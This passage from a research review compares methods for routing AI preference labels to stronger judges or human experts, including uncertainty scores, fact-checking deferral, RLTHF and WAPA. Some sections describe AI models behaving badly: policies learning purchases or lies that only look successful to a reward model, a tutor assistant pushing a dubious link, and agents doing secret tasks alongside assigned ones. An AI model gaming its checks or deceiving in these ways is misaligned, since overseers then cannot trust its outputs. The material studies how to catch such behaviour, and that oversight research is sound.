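where λ, set to 10, controls how quickly u grows. Each training pair shrinks C in the direction of its own features, so a familiar comparison has a u close to the minimum of 1. For example, if 400 training pairs had the same features as the new comparison, and the model were undecided about all of them, u would be about 1.05. With 40 such pairs it would be 1.41, and with four it would be 3.3. Dividing g by u also pulls predictions on unfamiliar comparisons towards zero.

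On both of the team's benchmarks, the reward model was less accurate on comparisons with higher u, so the score can be used to find mistakes. Adding SNGP changed the model's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### How the verdicts enter training

The developer sets a threshold for the uncertainty u. The system uses the reward model's prediction p when u is below the threshold and sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1 when u is above it. DeepSeek-R1 then picks one of the two responses or declares a tie. In training, the system converts a win into a reward difference of 2, a loss into −2 and a tie into 0.

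The policy learns through RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which is similar to GRPO. It writes four responses to each prompt, which gives six pairs to compare. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is its average reward difference from the other three.

Suppose the reward model scores the first of four responses 0.3 above the second, 0.5 above the third and 0.4 above the fourth. The first response's advantage is the average of these margins, 0.4, so training makes it more probable. If DeepSeek-R1 judges the last comparison instead and prefers the fourth response, that margin becomes −2 and the advantage falls to −0.4, so this one verdict causes training to make the first response less probable.

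SOLiD collects all its expert labels before reinforcement learning starts. Here the judge reads responses that the policy has just generated, so it can correct the reward model when the policy finds a new way to score well, but training has to wait for the verdicts. This is feasible with an AI judge that handles 200 requests a minute, as DeepSeek-R1 did in these experiments, but would be much harder with human experts.

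### Accuracy with the same number of calls

The team tested both rules on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses, and on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 pairs designed to test whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style. For each threshold, they counted the comparisons above it and sent the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge.

| Benchmark | Calls to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs judged | Accuracy, random pairs judged | Difference (points) |
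|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 58 (1.9%) | 88.0% | 87.2% | 0.8 |
| RewardBench | 274 (9.2%) | 89.2% | 87.5% | 1.7 |
| RewardBench | 719 (24.1%) | 90.6% | 88.2% | 2.4 |
| RewardBench | 1,270 (42.5%) | 91.6% | 89.1% | 2.5 |
| RM-Bench | 242 (2.0%) | 68.7% | 68.5% | 0.2 |
| RM-Bench | 1,285 (10.7%) | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1.6 |
| RM-Bench | 3,188 (26.7%) | 76.6% | 73.5% | 3.1 |
| RM-Bench | 5,270 (44.1%) | 81.9% | 77.1% | 4.8 |

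On its own, the reward model scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, while the judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.3% and 88.1%. On RM-Bench, sending the judge the most uncertain 44% of pairs achieved 69% of the improvement available from sending it every pair. Sending a random 44% achieved 45%, as expected from random selection.

Random checks matched or beat detector-guided allocation in a few cases. On RewardBench's safety questions, they led at the two largest budgets, by 90.2% to 89.8% and by 91.6% to 90.0%. With only 242 calls on RM-Bench, they were 0.2 points ahead on both mathematics and code.

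DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took more time. With 719 calls on RewardBench, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty was still the better use of time, since it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random checks needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

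### What happened to the trained policies

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on 19,456 prompts, which produced about 117,000 comparisons per run. They tested the policies on three benchmarks that use an AI judge. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often the policy's answer beats an older GPT-4 model's, and the AlpacaEval figures below are adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

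| Comparisons sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 7,668 uncertain (6.6%) | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| 7,523 random (6.4%) | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 10,522 uncertain (9.0%) | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| 10,854 random (9.3%) | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| 21,363 uncertain (18.3%) | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 20,474 random (17.5%) | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

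Choosing by uncertainty did better in eight of the nine match-ups, all except MT-Bench at the smallest budget. The margins were 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard and 0.5 to 1.2 on AlpacaEval.

The eight wins are weaker evidence than they look. They come from only three pairs of policies, because the paper gives results for one policy per setting. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way and overlap at every budget. The policy with 7,523 random checks also scored 1.6 points lower on Arena-Hard than the policy with none. Better labels should not normally make a policy worse, so this drop suggests how much runs can vary.

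The number of calls to the judge also depends on the policy's responses. At a threshold of 1.35, about a quarter of the benchmark pairs went to the judge but only 6.6% of the comparisons in training did, presumably because the policy's own responses were more like the reward model's training data. A developer would have to set the threshold using the policy's own responses and keep adjusting it to stay within budget.

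### Mixed results in 2026

Later studies tried similar rules in other settings. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a cheap commercial judge, JEV, which returns a probability for each possible verdict. When JEV's highest probability was below 0.9, they sent the item to GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much per judgement. This method was 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.0% for sending items to GPT-6 at random with the same expected spend. They did not train any policies.

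Repeated calls to a cheap judge may be a better use of money than sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger one. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) used variation in a judge's scores to decide when to call a stronger model. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Asking a small model eight times and combining its answers reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. Repetition reduces random errors, but it won't correct consistent ones, such as accepting the same false claim every time.

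*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from using uncertainty to select data when training policies with DPO on their own fresh responses. Selection took about 20 times as long per training cycle as random choice. The rule picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Pairs it didn't pick got no label, not even from a cheap labeller. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict Xu and colleagues, but it shows that random choice is a strong baseline.

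Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained models on mathematics problems, and used the correct answer as the label for 20% of the problems and the most common answer among the model's own attempts for the rest. Choosing the 20% where the attempts disagreed most beat random choice for an 8-billion-parameter model, by 36.9% to 35.5%, but did worse than random choice for the two smaller models. When most attempts agreed on a wrong answer, the model looked certain and training reinforced the error.

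Wang and colleagues did better by predicting how much a correct answer would change the training signal. Their full method averaged 43.6% on the largest model. It also discarded problems with doubtful labels, so better selection accounts for only part of the gain.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that learns to shop online. A simulator predicted, using few resources, whether each purchase met the customer's requirements, and replaying the actions in the real test environment gave the correct answer. The training method, GRPO, learns from differences between the attempts in a group, so labels that are all wrong in the same way don't mislead it about which attempt was better. The researchers therefore checked the groups in which corrections would probably change those differences most.

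With a quarter of groups checked, a policy that had already trained in the simulator succeeded on 61.0% of test tasks under targeted checks, compared with 53.5% under random checks. For policies trained from scratch, targeted checks led by an average of only 2.5 points over three runs. Checking the groups with the most uncertain predictions did worse than random checks, with 57.2% success compared with 62.0%, in a single from-scratch run on a larger set of 500 tasks.

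These comparisons don't count the 13,248 verified outcomes that Mao and colleagues used to train the rule's classifier. Detector routing similarly relies on known lies. A classifier trained on 1,024 outcomes also beat random checks in the one run that tested it.

### Would uncertainty find a convincing lie?

A labeller can be confident and wrong, because u does not depend on whether the training labels were correct. If every training label were reversed and the features were unchanged, each pᵢ would change sign, but σ(pᵢ)(1 − σ(pᵢ)) would stay the same, and so would u. If the people who labelled the training data were often fooled by a certain kind of lie, the reward model would therefore learn to prefer that lie, and u would tend to be low for comparisons containing it.

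If u were unrelated to honesty, sending 15% of comparisons to the judge would cover about 15% of the lies, the same as random checks. If the reward model were more familiar with lies of this kind than with other responses, fewer than 15% of them would reach the judge.

Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. Only correctness directly concerns the truth, and the study did not test for deception.

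The hard part of RM-Bench comes closest to testing whether the uncertainty score finds comparisons in which style misleads the reward model, because the worse response there has the more elaborate style. The reward model alone picked the better response only 44.9% of the time, which is below chance. With 5,270 judge calls across the whole benchmark, choosing comparisons by uncertainty raised this to 65.3%, compared with 59.1% for choosing them at random. So the score does find some of these comparisons. But sending every comparison to the judge would have given 78.9%, so many of the reward model's mistakes were in comparisons that had low uncertainty scores. The gain may also come more from unfamiliar subjects than from misleading style, since RM-Bench contains a lot of mathematics and code.

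Li and colleagues measured the problem more directly on the same benchmark. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was more elaborate in style, and on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was. Its confidence predicted whether it was right with an AUC of 0.84 when the styles matched and 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate. To match GPT-6 on these misleading pairs, JEV would have had to defer on 76% of them.

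Confidence was uninformative when the judges had to spot invented claims in general answers without reference material. JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUC was 0.498, no better than chance. The more expensive GPT-5.4 was right only 56.0% of the time, so sending it the difficult cases would have helped little.

Training can make confident errors more common. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the simulator wrongly accepted 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 updates and 131 after 75, as the policy learned to produce purchases that only looked successful. A policy trained with Xu and colleagues' method could also learn lies that the reward model scores highly and with little uncertainty. The method would not send these lies to the judge, just as experts don't review lies that score below a detector's threshold.

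Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a model is trained with an automatic checker, what the developer can observe during training is generally not enough to identify the wrong answers the checker accepts. Reducing those errors without losing correct answers requires extra information about correctness from audits.

Before relying on uncertainty, a developer can at least measure how often the reward model is confidently wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, reports this rate for each model. A developer could apply the same measure to a few hundred lies that experts have identified and see what share of them the reward model confidently prefers to the truth.

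Another safeguard is to choose some checks without using the cheap judge's scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitoring system that sends at least a minimum share of items, chosen at random, to a strong judge, and raises that share as evidence of a problem builds up from earlier checks. The system ignores the cheap judge's score because the cheap judge can't detect the kind of change the system is meant to catch.

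## Dividing fact-checks between an AI rater and assisted people

In a 2025 fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, people did the expensive labelling. The lie-detector studies had used fixed scores in place of experts, and the work on uncertain comparisons had used a stronger AI model. An AI rater checked every sentence, and the DeepMind team relied on people for the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The combined labels were more accurate than those of the AI or the people alone. But people who also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning often repeated its mistakes.

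### How the work was divided

The team collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. These raters are the study's closest equivalent to the experts in earlier sections, but the team used their labels only to score the AI and the other raters.

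The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives an overall verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, with

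confidence = valid runs that gave the most common verdict / all valid runs

The only verdicts were accurate and inaccurate, so confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1. If 20 of 33 valid runs return "accurate" for a sentence, the confidence is 0.61, and if 21 do, it is 0.64.

The rule keeps the AI's rating when its confidence is above 0.62 and otherwise uses the majority vote of the human raters. In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences without help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. The last column of the table is calculated from the team's other figures.

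| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with low confidence | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Combined | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

The team did not test random selection, but its figures allow an estimate. If people had rated 280 sentences chosen at random, the expected accuracy would be

87.7% − (280 / 1,918) × (87.7% − 80.6%) = 86.7%

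That is worse than using the AI alone. An appendix to the study gives the people's accuracy as 84.7%, which would make the result 87.3%, still below the AI's. In the lie-detector calculations, every expert review of a lie improves the labels, so random checks help if there are enough of them. Here the people cost more than the AI and were less accurate overall, so asking them helped only on sentences where they did better than the AI.

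If the specially trained raters had done the reviews and always matched the reference labels, reviewing 280 random sentences would have given 89.5%, and reviewing the 280 low-confidence ones would have given 93.5%. Random checks by the trained raters would therefore have been about as good as targeted checks by ordinary raters.

The improvement from 87.7% to 89.3% was statistically significant, but it took about 1,540 ratings of 280 sentences to correct a net 30 labels. At the next round's pace of about 14 ratings an hour, each net correction would have taken more than three and a half hours. The team also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which it measured accuracy, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

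The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. Its confidence was above the threshold on more than half of them (about 125), so the rule would never send those to people. The team did not train a policy on these labels, so the study doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the errors the rule misses.

### Little gain on other tasks, and none on deception

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on 1,586 questions covering reading comprehension, science, reasoning puzzles, factual research and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the people were experienced online raters but not specialists. The researchers chose their thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 60%, which avoids the DeepMind study's problem.

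The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the people's majority vote on 49.9%, and the best combination of the two on 69.3%. A gain that small over the AI alone could easily be chance, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% probability of detecting it. Even perfect routing could have added only 8.9 percentage points, the share of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. Adding unassisted people helped most on factual research, the task most like DeepMind's, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%.

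The three deception tasks matter most for detector routing. People and the AI read conversations and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In some conversations, a tutor tried to get its student to click a dubious link, and in others an agent carried out a secret task alongside its assigned one. Combining the AI's answers with the unassisted majority vote gave no improvement on any of the three tasks. The AI's confidence had an AUC of about 0.50, so it was no higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

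People could still have helped on some of these conversations. In the tutoring task, people caught assistants that were coaxing personal information out of a user, while the AI caught suspicious links. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest using probes on the model's activations to find confident errors, which would make the method more like detector routing.

### What people saw beside the sentence

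The DeepMind team also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. It ran ten versions of the task with separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

- One group saw only the search queries and results.
- One saw these and the evidence, meaning the quotations that the AI had selected.
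- Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence score.
- One saw a "debate", with one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

Each person rated about 36 sentences. The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for the conditions with published figures. The 45% is an estimate from the other numbers in its row.

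| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Not significantly different from no help | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
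| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Compared with unassisted people, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were much more accurate on sentences the AI got right and much less accurate on sentences it got wrong. The team calls this lower accuracy on the AI's mistakes over-reliance. It also occurred when people saw only the overall verdict and a confidence score. With the verdict alone, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was lower too, but the drop was not statistically significant.

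Routing makes over-reliance on the AI more harmful. The AI is wrong on about one in eight of all 1,918 sentences, so copying it does limited damage overall, but it is wrong on about two in five of the sentences that the rule sends to people.

Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The support for this result is moderate, since its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons. But the effect has a plausible explanation, since a quotation can be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and readers who see no verdict have to reach their own conclusion.

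Warnings and bonuses did not prevent over-reliance. Every assisted group read a warning that the AI's output could be misleading. In a separate test, the team offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who was at least 80% accurate. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse on the claims it got wrong than unassisted people offered the same bonus.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, and the 5.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

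### The benefit faded with practice

The DeepMind team then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence, and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Assistance may not account for all of that two-point gain. The comparison used unassisted ratings from the first round, and the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

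A third round tested this with much larger groups, averaging 471 people, and covered all 1,918 sentences. The individual accuracy of unassisted people across the whole set rose to 82.7%, from 75.1% in the first round. Some of this improvement could be due to selection, if better raters were more likely to return, but many had also practised on this task or similar ones.

| What people saw in the third round | Combined accuracy, majority vote |
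|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing people everything, including the confidence score, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Dividing the work still helped, since every combination was more accurate than the AI alone (87.7%).

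A developer therefore can't test a form of assistance once and assume it will keep working. Experts who label for months will become more skilled, and advice that helped them at first may start to hold them back. To notice this, the developer would need to keep having experts label some responses without the advice and compare the results.

### Showing the alarm to the expert

A developer who uses a detector to choose which responses go to an expert faces a similar choice about whether to show the expert the detector's flag. The lie-detector experiments don't test the effect of showing it, because the simulated expert gives a lie the same score either way. With real experts, showing the flag is a second intervention that could change their labels in either direction.

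SOLiD-Defer automatically marks down every flagged response. An expert who always accepted the flag would produce the same labels, but the developer would still pay for the reviews. An expert who distrusted the detector might approve lies it had correctly flagged.

People often distrust a detector's accusations in particular. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 2,040 people to judge short statements about weekend plans, half of them false. People working alone were right 46.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for people who were automatically shown a lie detector's verdict and 66.9% for the detector itself. When the detector classified a statement as a lie, only 40% of the people who were automatically shown its verdict agreed, compared with 85% of those who had paid a small fee to see it.

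The published rates imply that people called about 16% of the lies false when working alone and 37% when they automatically saw the detector's verdict, although the detector had flagged 81%. If experts behaved like this, most of the detector's benefit would not reach the labels. Experts should do better than these judges, who had no way to check a stranger's plans. A wrong accusation could also cost the writer money, a risk that would not arise with an AI model's response.

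A high confidence score may not persuade people either. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people the verdicts of a supposed lie detector. People departed further from the verdicts that were more confident, especially when these were accusations. Their input either worsened the detector's judgements or failed to improve them. The DeepMind raters erred in the opposite direction, so a developer would have to test how its own experts respond to a flag.

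People can judge a case more accurately when told only that the AI passed it to them because its confidence was low. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people looked for animals in wildlife photographs that an AI had passed to them. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told that the AI had deferred. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. When the prediction was wrong and they weren't told about the deferral, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

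A similar note had a side effect in a medical study. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with breathing failure. Their accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when they saw wrong predictions. When the system replaced those predictions with a message that it was deferring to the clinician, accuracy was 55%. But clinicians then missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition.

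Showing experts the detector's flags can also distort estimates of its accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community discussions and gave some of them suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people adopted many of them, and AI models scored higher when graded against the resulting labels. Similarly, if experts see the flags and tend to agree with them, a developer who uses their labels to estimate the detector's false positive rate will get a figure that is too low.

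The simplest precaution is to hide the flag until the expert has recorded a judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, does this with its AI suggestions. The experts can then use the AI's output to catch something they overlooked, and the developer still has their independent answers.

Experts who review only flagged responses will soon notice that most of them are deceptive, even if the flag is hidden. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 64% of the 125 flagged ones were lies. Mixing in 125 randomly chosen unflagged responses would reduce the share of lies to about 33%, but it would also double the number of reviews.

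## Choosing comparisons where the AI label is probably wrong

Selecting comparisons by the AI's confidence, as in the DeepMind study, misses the AI's confident mistakes. Two other methods look for evidence that the AI's label is wrong, however confident the AI is. RLTHF checks each label against the pattern in all the other labels, and WAPA checks it against other models' predictions. Both keep AI labels for most comparisons and collect human labels for the rest. In tests, both produced better policies than assigning the same number of human labels at random. But neither method is likely to find an error that all the models share.

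### RLTHF: labels that don't fit the pattern

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every comparison and then trained a reward model on those labels. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.) They used the reward model to score the same comparisons it had learned from:

gap = r(response the AI chose) − r(response the AI rejected)

The reward model learns the preferences that most of the labels share. A large positive gap means the label fits those preferences, and a gap near zero means the reward model scores the two responses about equally. A negative gap means it scores the rejected response higher. For example, if GPT-4o usually chooses summaries that mention the writer's main problem but once chose a summary that left it out, that label will probably have a negative gap.

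The team ranked all the comparisons by gap and plotted them as a curve, which bends sharply in two places. Labels above the upper bend, the "elbow", are mostly correct. Labels below the lower one, the "knee", are much less reliable. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone. The cut-off mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow is at a gap of 3, the system reverses every label with a gap below −3.
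2. People label a batch of comparisons, starting from that cut-off.
3. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from well above the knee. It doesn't train on the doubtful labels in between.
4. The new reward model ranks all the comparisons again.

The team ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labelled the whole dataset. In total, people labelled about 9,700 (6%) of the 161,000 comparisons of chatbot replies in HH-RLHF and about 6,500 (7%) of the 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries in TL;DR.

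On HH-RLHF, reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6%, and on TL;DR it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then used DPO to train 3-billion-parameter policies on the relabelled datasets. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each policy's response to the pre-DPO model's response.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
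| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every comparison | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each figure comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so its sampling error is about 1.5 points either way. RLTHF's lead over random selection on HH-RLHF is well above that. Its lead over full human labelling is less certain, and the paper gives only one result per setting.

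### How much of the gain comes from better selection?

Choosing the right comparisons can't alone explain a 15-point rise in accuracy. About a quarter of GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF were wrong, so human labels on a random 6% of comparisons would correct about 1.5% of all labels. Choosing only comparisons with wrong labels would correct 6%. The rest of the gain must come from the reward model applying what it learned from the human labels to comparisons that people didn't review.

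The random baseline mixed the human labels with GPT-4o's, but didn't repeat the human labels, remove doubtful AI labels or relabel the dataset. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ran RLTHF without repeating human labels or removing doubtful AI ones, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps, it reached 87.7%. Random checks might also do much better with these steps, but the team didn't test that.

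Because the method used only a quarter of the data, the 6% budget meant that people labelled about 24% of the comparisons in that quarter, which is close to the share that GPT-4o got wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses an AI critic to find doubtful labels, similarly recommends measuring the AI's error rate and having people label that share of the data, plus a buffer because the critic misses some errors. An extra 10% nearly closed the remaining gap in accuracy on four of six datasets.

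The "human" labels also call for some caution. The team revealed labels from the existing datasets rather than collecting new ones, and it had already changed many of them. It had trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. Policies trained on the altered labels did better than policies trained on the originals, so the changes probably corrected more errors than they introduced.

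But this makes the test easier for RLTHF, because the reference labels are ones that a reward model found consistent, and RLTHF uses a reward model to recover them. The team acknowledges that the original human errors tend to fall among the same hard comparisons that RLTHF selects. A developer buying new labels could therefore find that people are least reliable on the comparisons RLTHF sends them.

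### WAPA: labels that other models dispute

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem where the right label depends on the person. For example, a developer may want a model that serves both a user who wants step-by-step guidance and one who wants a short answer. Asking every user about every pair of responses would cost too much, so an AI model uses a profile of each person to predict which response they would prefer. The team's method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), selects which of these predictions to replace with the person's own answer.

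Let p be the base model's probability that the person prefers response A. Without a human label, p itself serves as the training label. Its squared error is (1 − p)² if the person prefers A and p² if the person prefers B. Nobody knows the answer yet, so WAPA takes the average prediction of three other models, μ, as the chance that the person prefers A. The expected error is then

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

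Suppose the base model gives a 90% probability that a person prefers A, but the other models give an average probability of 30%. Then s = 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57.

| Base model (p) | Other models' average (μ) | Expected error (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | Any value | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

WAPA would buy a human label for the first comparison before the second. Selecting by uncertainty, as in the earlier experiments with a costly AI judge, would do the opposite, because the base model is much less sure about the second. Looking for disagreement among the other three models could also miss the first comparison, since all three might predict 0.3 and so agree with one another.

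The score also equals (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The first term measures how far the base model is from the others, and the second measures how uncertain the others are. The first term accounts for most of the score's benefit. When Ding and colleagues selected comparisons by that term alone, average label quality changed by at most 0.07 percentage points, whereas selecting by the second term alone lowered it by more than 2 points.

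### Whose labels to buy

Buying labels wherever s is highest can leave some people poorly represented. WAPA therefore tracks a utility for each person, U, which is one minus the average expected error of that person's labels. A new human label is worth approximately

(s / M) × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where M is the number of comparisons per person and w is a fixed weight that the developer can raise for a chosen group. The setting ρ controls how much priority goes to people with low utility. At ρ = 1 they get none, and the team's main experiments used ρ = −5.

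Suppose one person's utility is 0.75 and another's is 0.90. At ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts (1.40 / 1.25)⁶ times as much for the first person, or about twice as much. A comparison with an expected error of 0.30 for the first person would rank above one with an expected error of 0.57 for the second. Each label raises the recipient's utility, so the first person's priority falls as their labels improve.

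WAPA picks the most valuable comparison, updates that person's utility and picks again until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that no other selection of the same size gives higher total welfare, which is the weighted sum of everyone's utilities after the ρ adjustment. Picking one at a time works because each label a person receives is worth no more than the one before and doesn't affect the value of anyone else's labels.

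The guarantee applies to welfare as estimated from the other models' predictions. If those predictions were badly wrong, the guarantee would still hold, but the selection would maximize an inaccurate estimate of welfare. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training on the selected labels produces the best policy.

### Results with a 20% budget

The main tests used Roleplay, a dataset of invented people with different tastes, grouped by region. The Africa collection, for instance, has 77 people with 612 comparisons each, so a 20% budget covers 9,424 labels. The base model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other three models were much stronger.

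Ding and colleagues trained policies with DPO on four collections. They tested how well each policy predicted preferences on new comparisons, both for people in the training data and for new people. In the last column of the table, 0% means the policy did no better than one trained only on AI labels, and 100% means it did as well as one trained entirely on true labels. The figures for random selection and active preference learning are calculated from the published scores.

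| How the method chose 20% of comparisons | Label quality, Africa | Share of the policy gap recovered, all four collections |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9% | 0% |
| Active preference learning (strongest implied preference) | 82.9% | 19–27% |
| Random | 85.5% | 36–43% |
| Entropy (base model most uncertain) | 86.8% | 40–49% |
| BAL-PM (model disagreement and varied prompts) | 87.0% | 50–59% |
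| Disagreement among the other three models | 87.4% | No policy trained |
| WAPA | 90.2% | 75–86% |

WAPA recovered roughly twice as much of the gap as random selection in every collection. Each result comes from a single training run, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the pattern held across collections. In the Africa collection, perfect knowledge of the AI's errors would have raised label quality to 96.7% with the same budget. WAPA achieved 56% of that improvement and random selection 25%.

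Policies trained on true labels predicted 77–78% of preferences correctly, only slightly more than the 74–75% for policies trained on AI labels alone. WAPA beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, WAPA recovered only 28–33% of the gap, compared with 23–24% for random selection. That measure takes the policy's confidence into account. On accuracy alone, WAPA beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.6 points, a larger lead than with Qwen.

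Giving some people extra weight had little effect on the policies. When the team doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people and set ρ to 1, that group received over a third of the budget, and its label quality rose by 9 to 10 points. But in the two collections where the team trained policies with these settings, predictions for the group became about 0.1 points worse. WAPA did help the people whom the policies served worst, but it helped them about as much when everyone had equal weight, so the improvement seems to come from finding wrong labels, regardless of whose they are.

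A developer who uses WAPA could also replace the base model's predictions with the average of the three stronger models' predictions, which already cover every preference. In the Africa collection, using this average as the AI label raised label quality from 81.9% to 85.3% without any human labels, almost as much as having humans label a random 20%. With the better AI labels, WAPA's lead over random selection fell from about 4.7 points to 1.6. The team didn't train policies on these labels. The label budget also leaves out the compute used for the predictions, and the three models processed about 510 million tokens for Roleplay.

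An AI model generated Roleplay's preferences, which may be easier for other AI models to predict than real people's preferences. The team also tested selection on survey answers from 3,130 Americans but didn't train any policies on them. Average label quality in that test was about 3 points higher than with the best competing method. In both datasets the answers already existed, so the tests don't show whether people would answer the selected questions carefully.

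The only test with new human judgements was small. Thirteen raters ranked the policies' written responses in 96 cases. On average, they ranked responses from WAPA above those from random selection and about level with those from full labelling. But in the 20 cases that several people rated, the raters agreed on which of two responses was better only 48% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

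### Errors that the models share

Suppose an answer is false but persuasive, and the base model and the other three models all give it a 90% chance of being the better response. WAPA's expected error is then 0.09, far below the 0.25 for a comparison that the base model is unsure about, so this comparison would be among the last to receive a human label.

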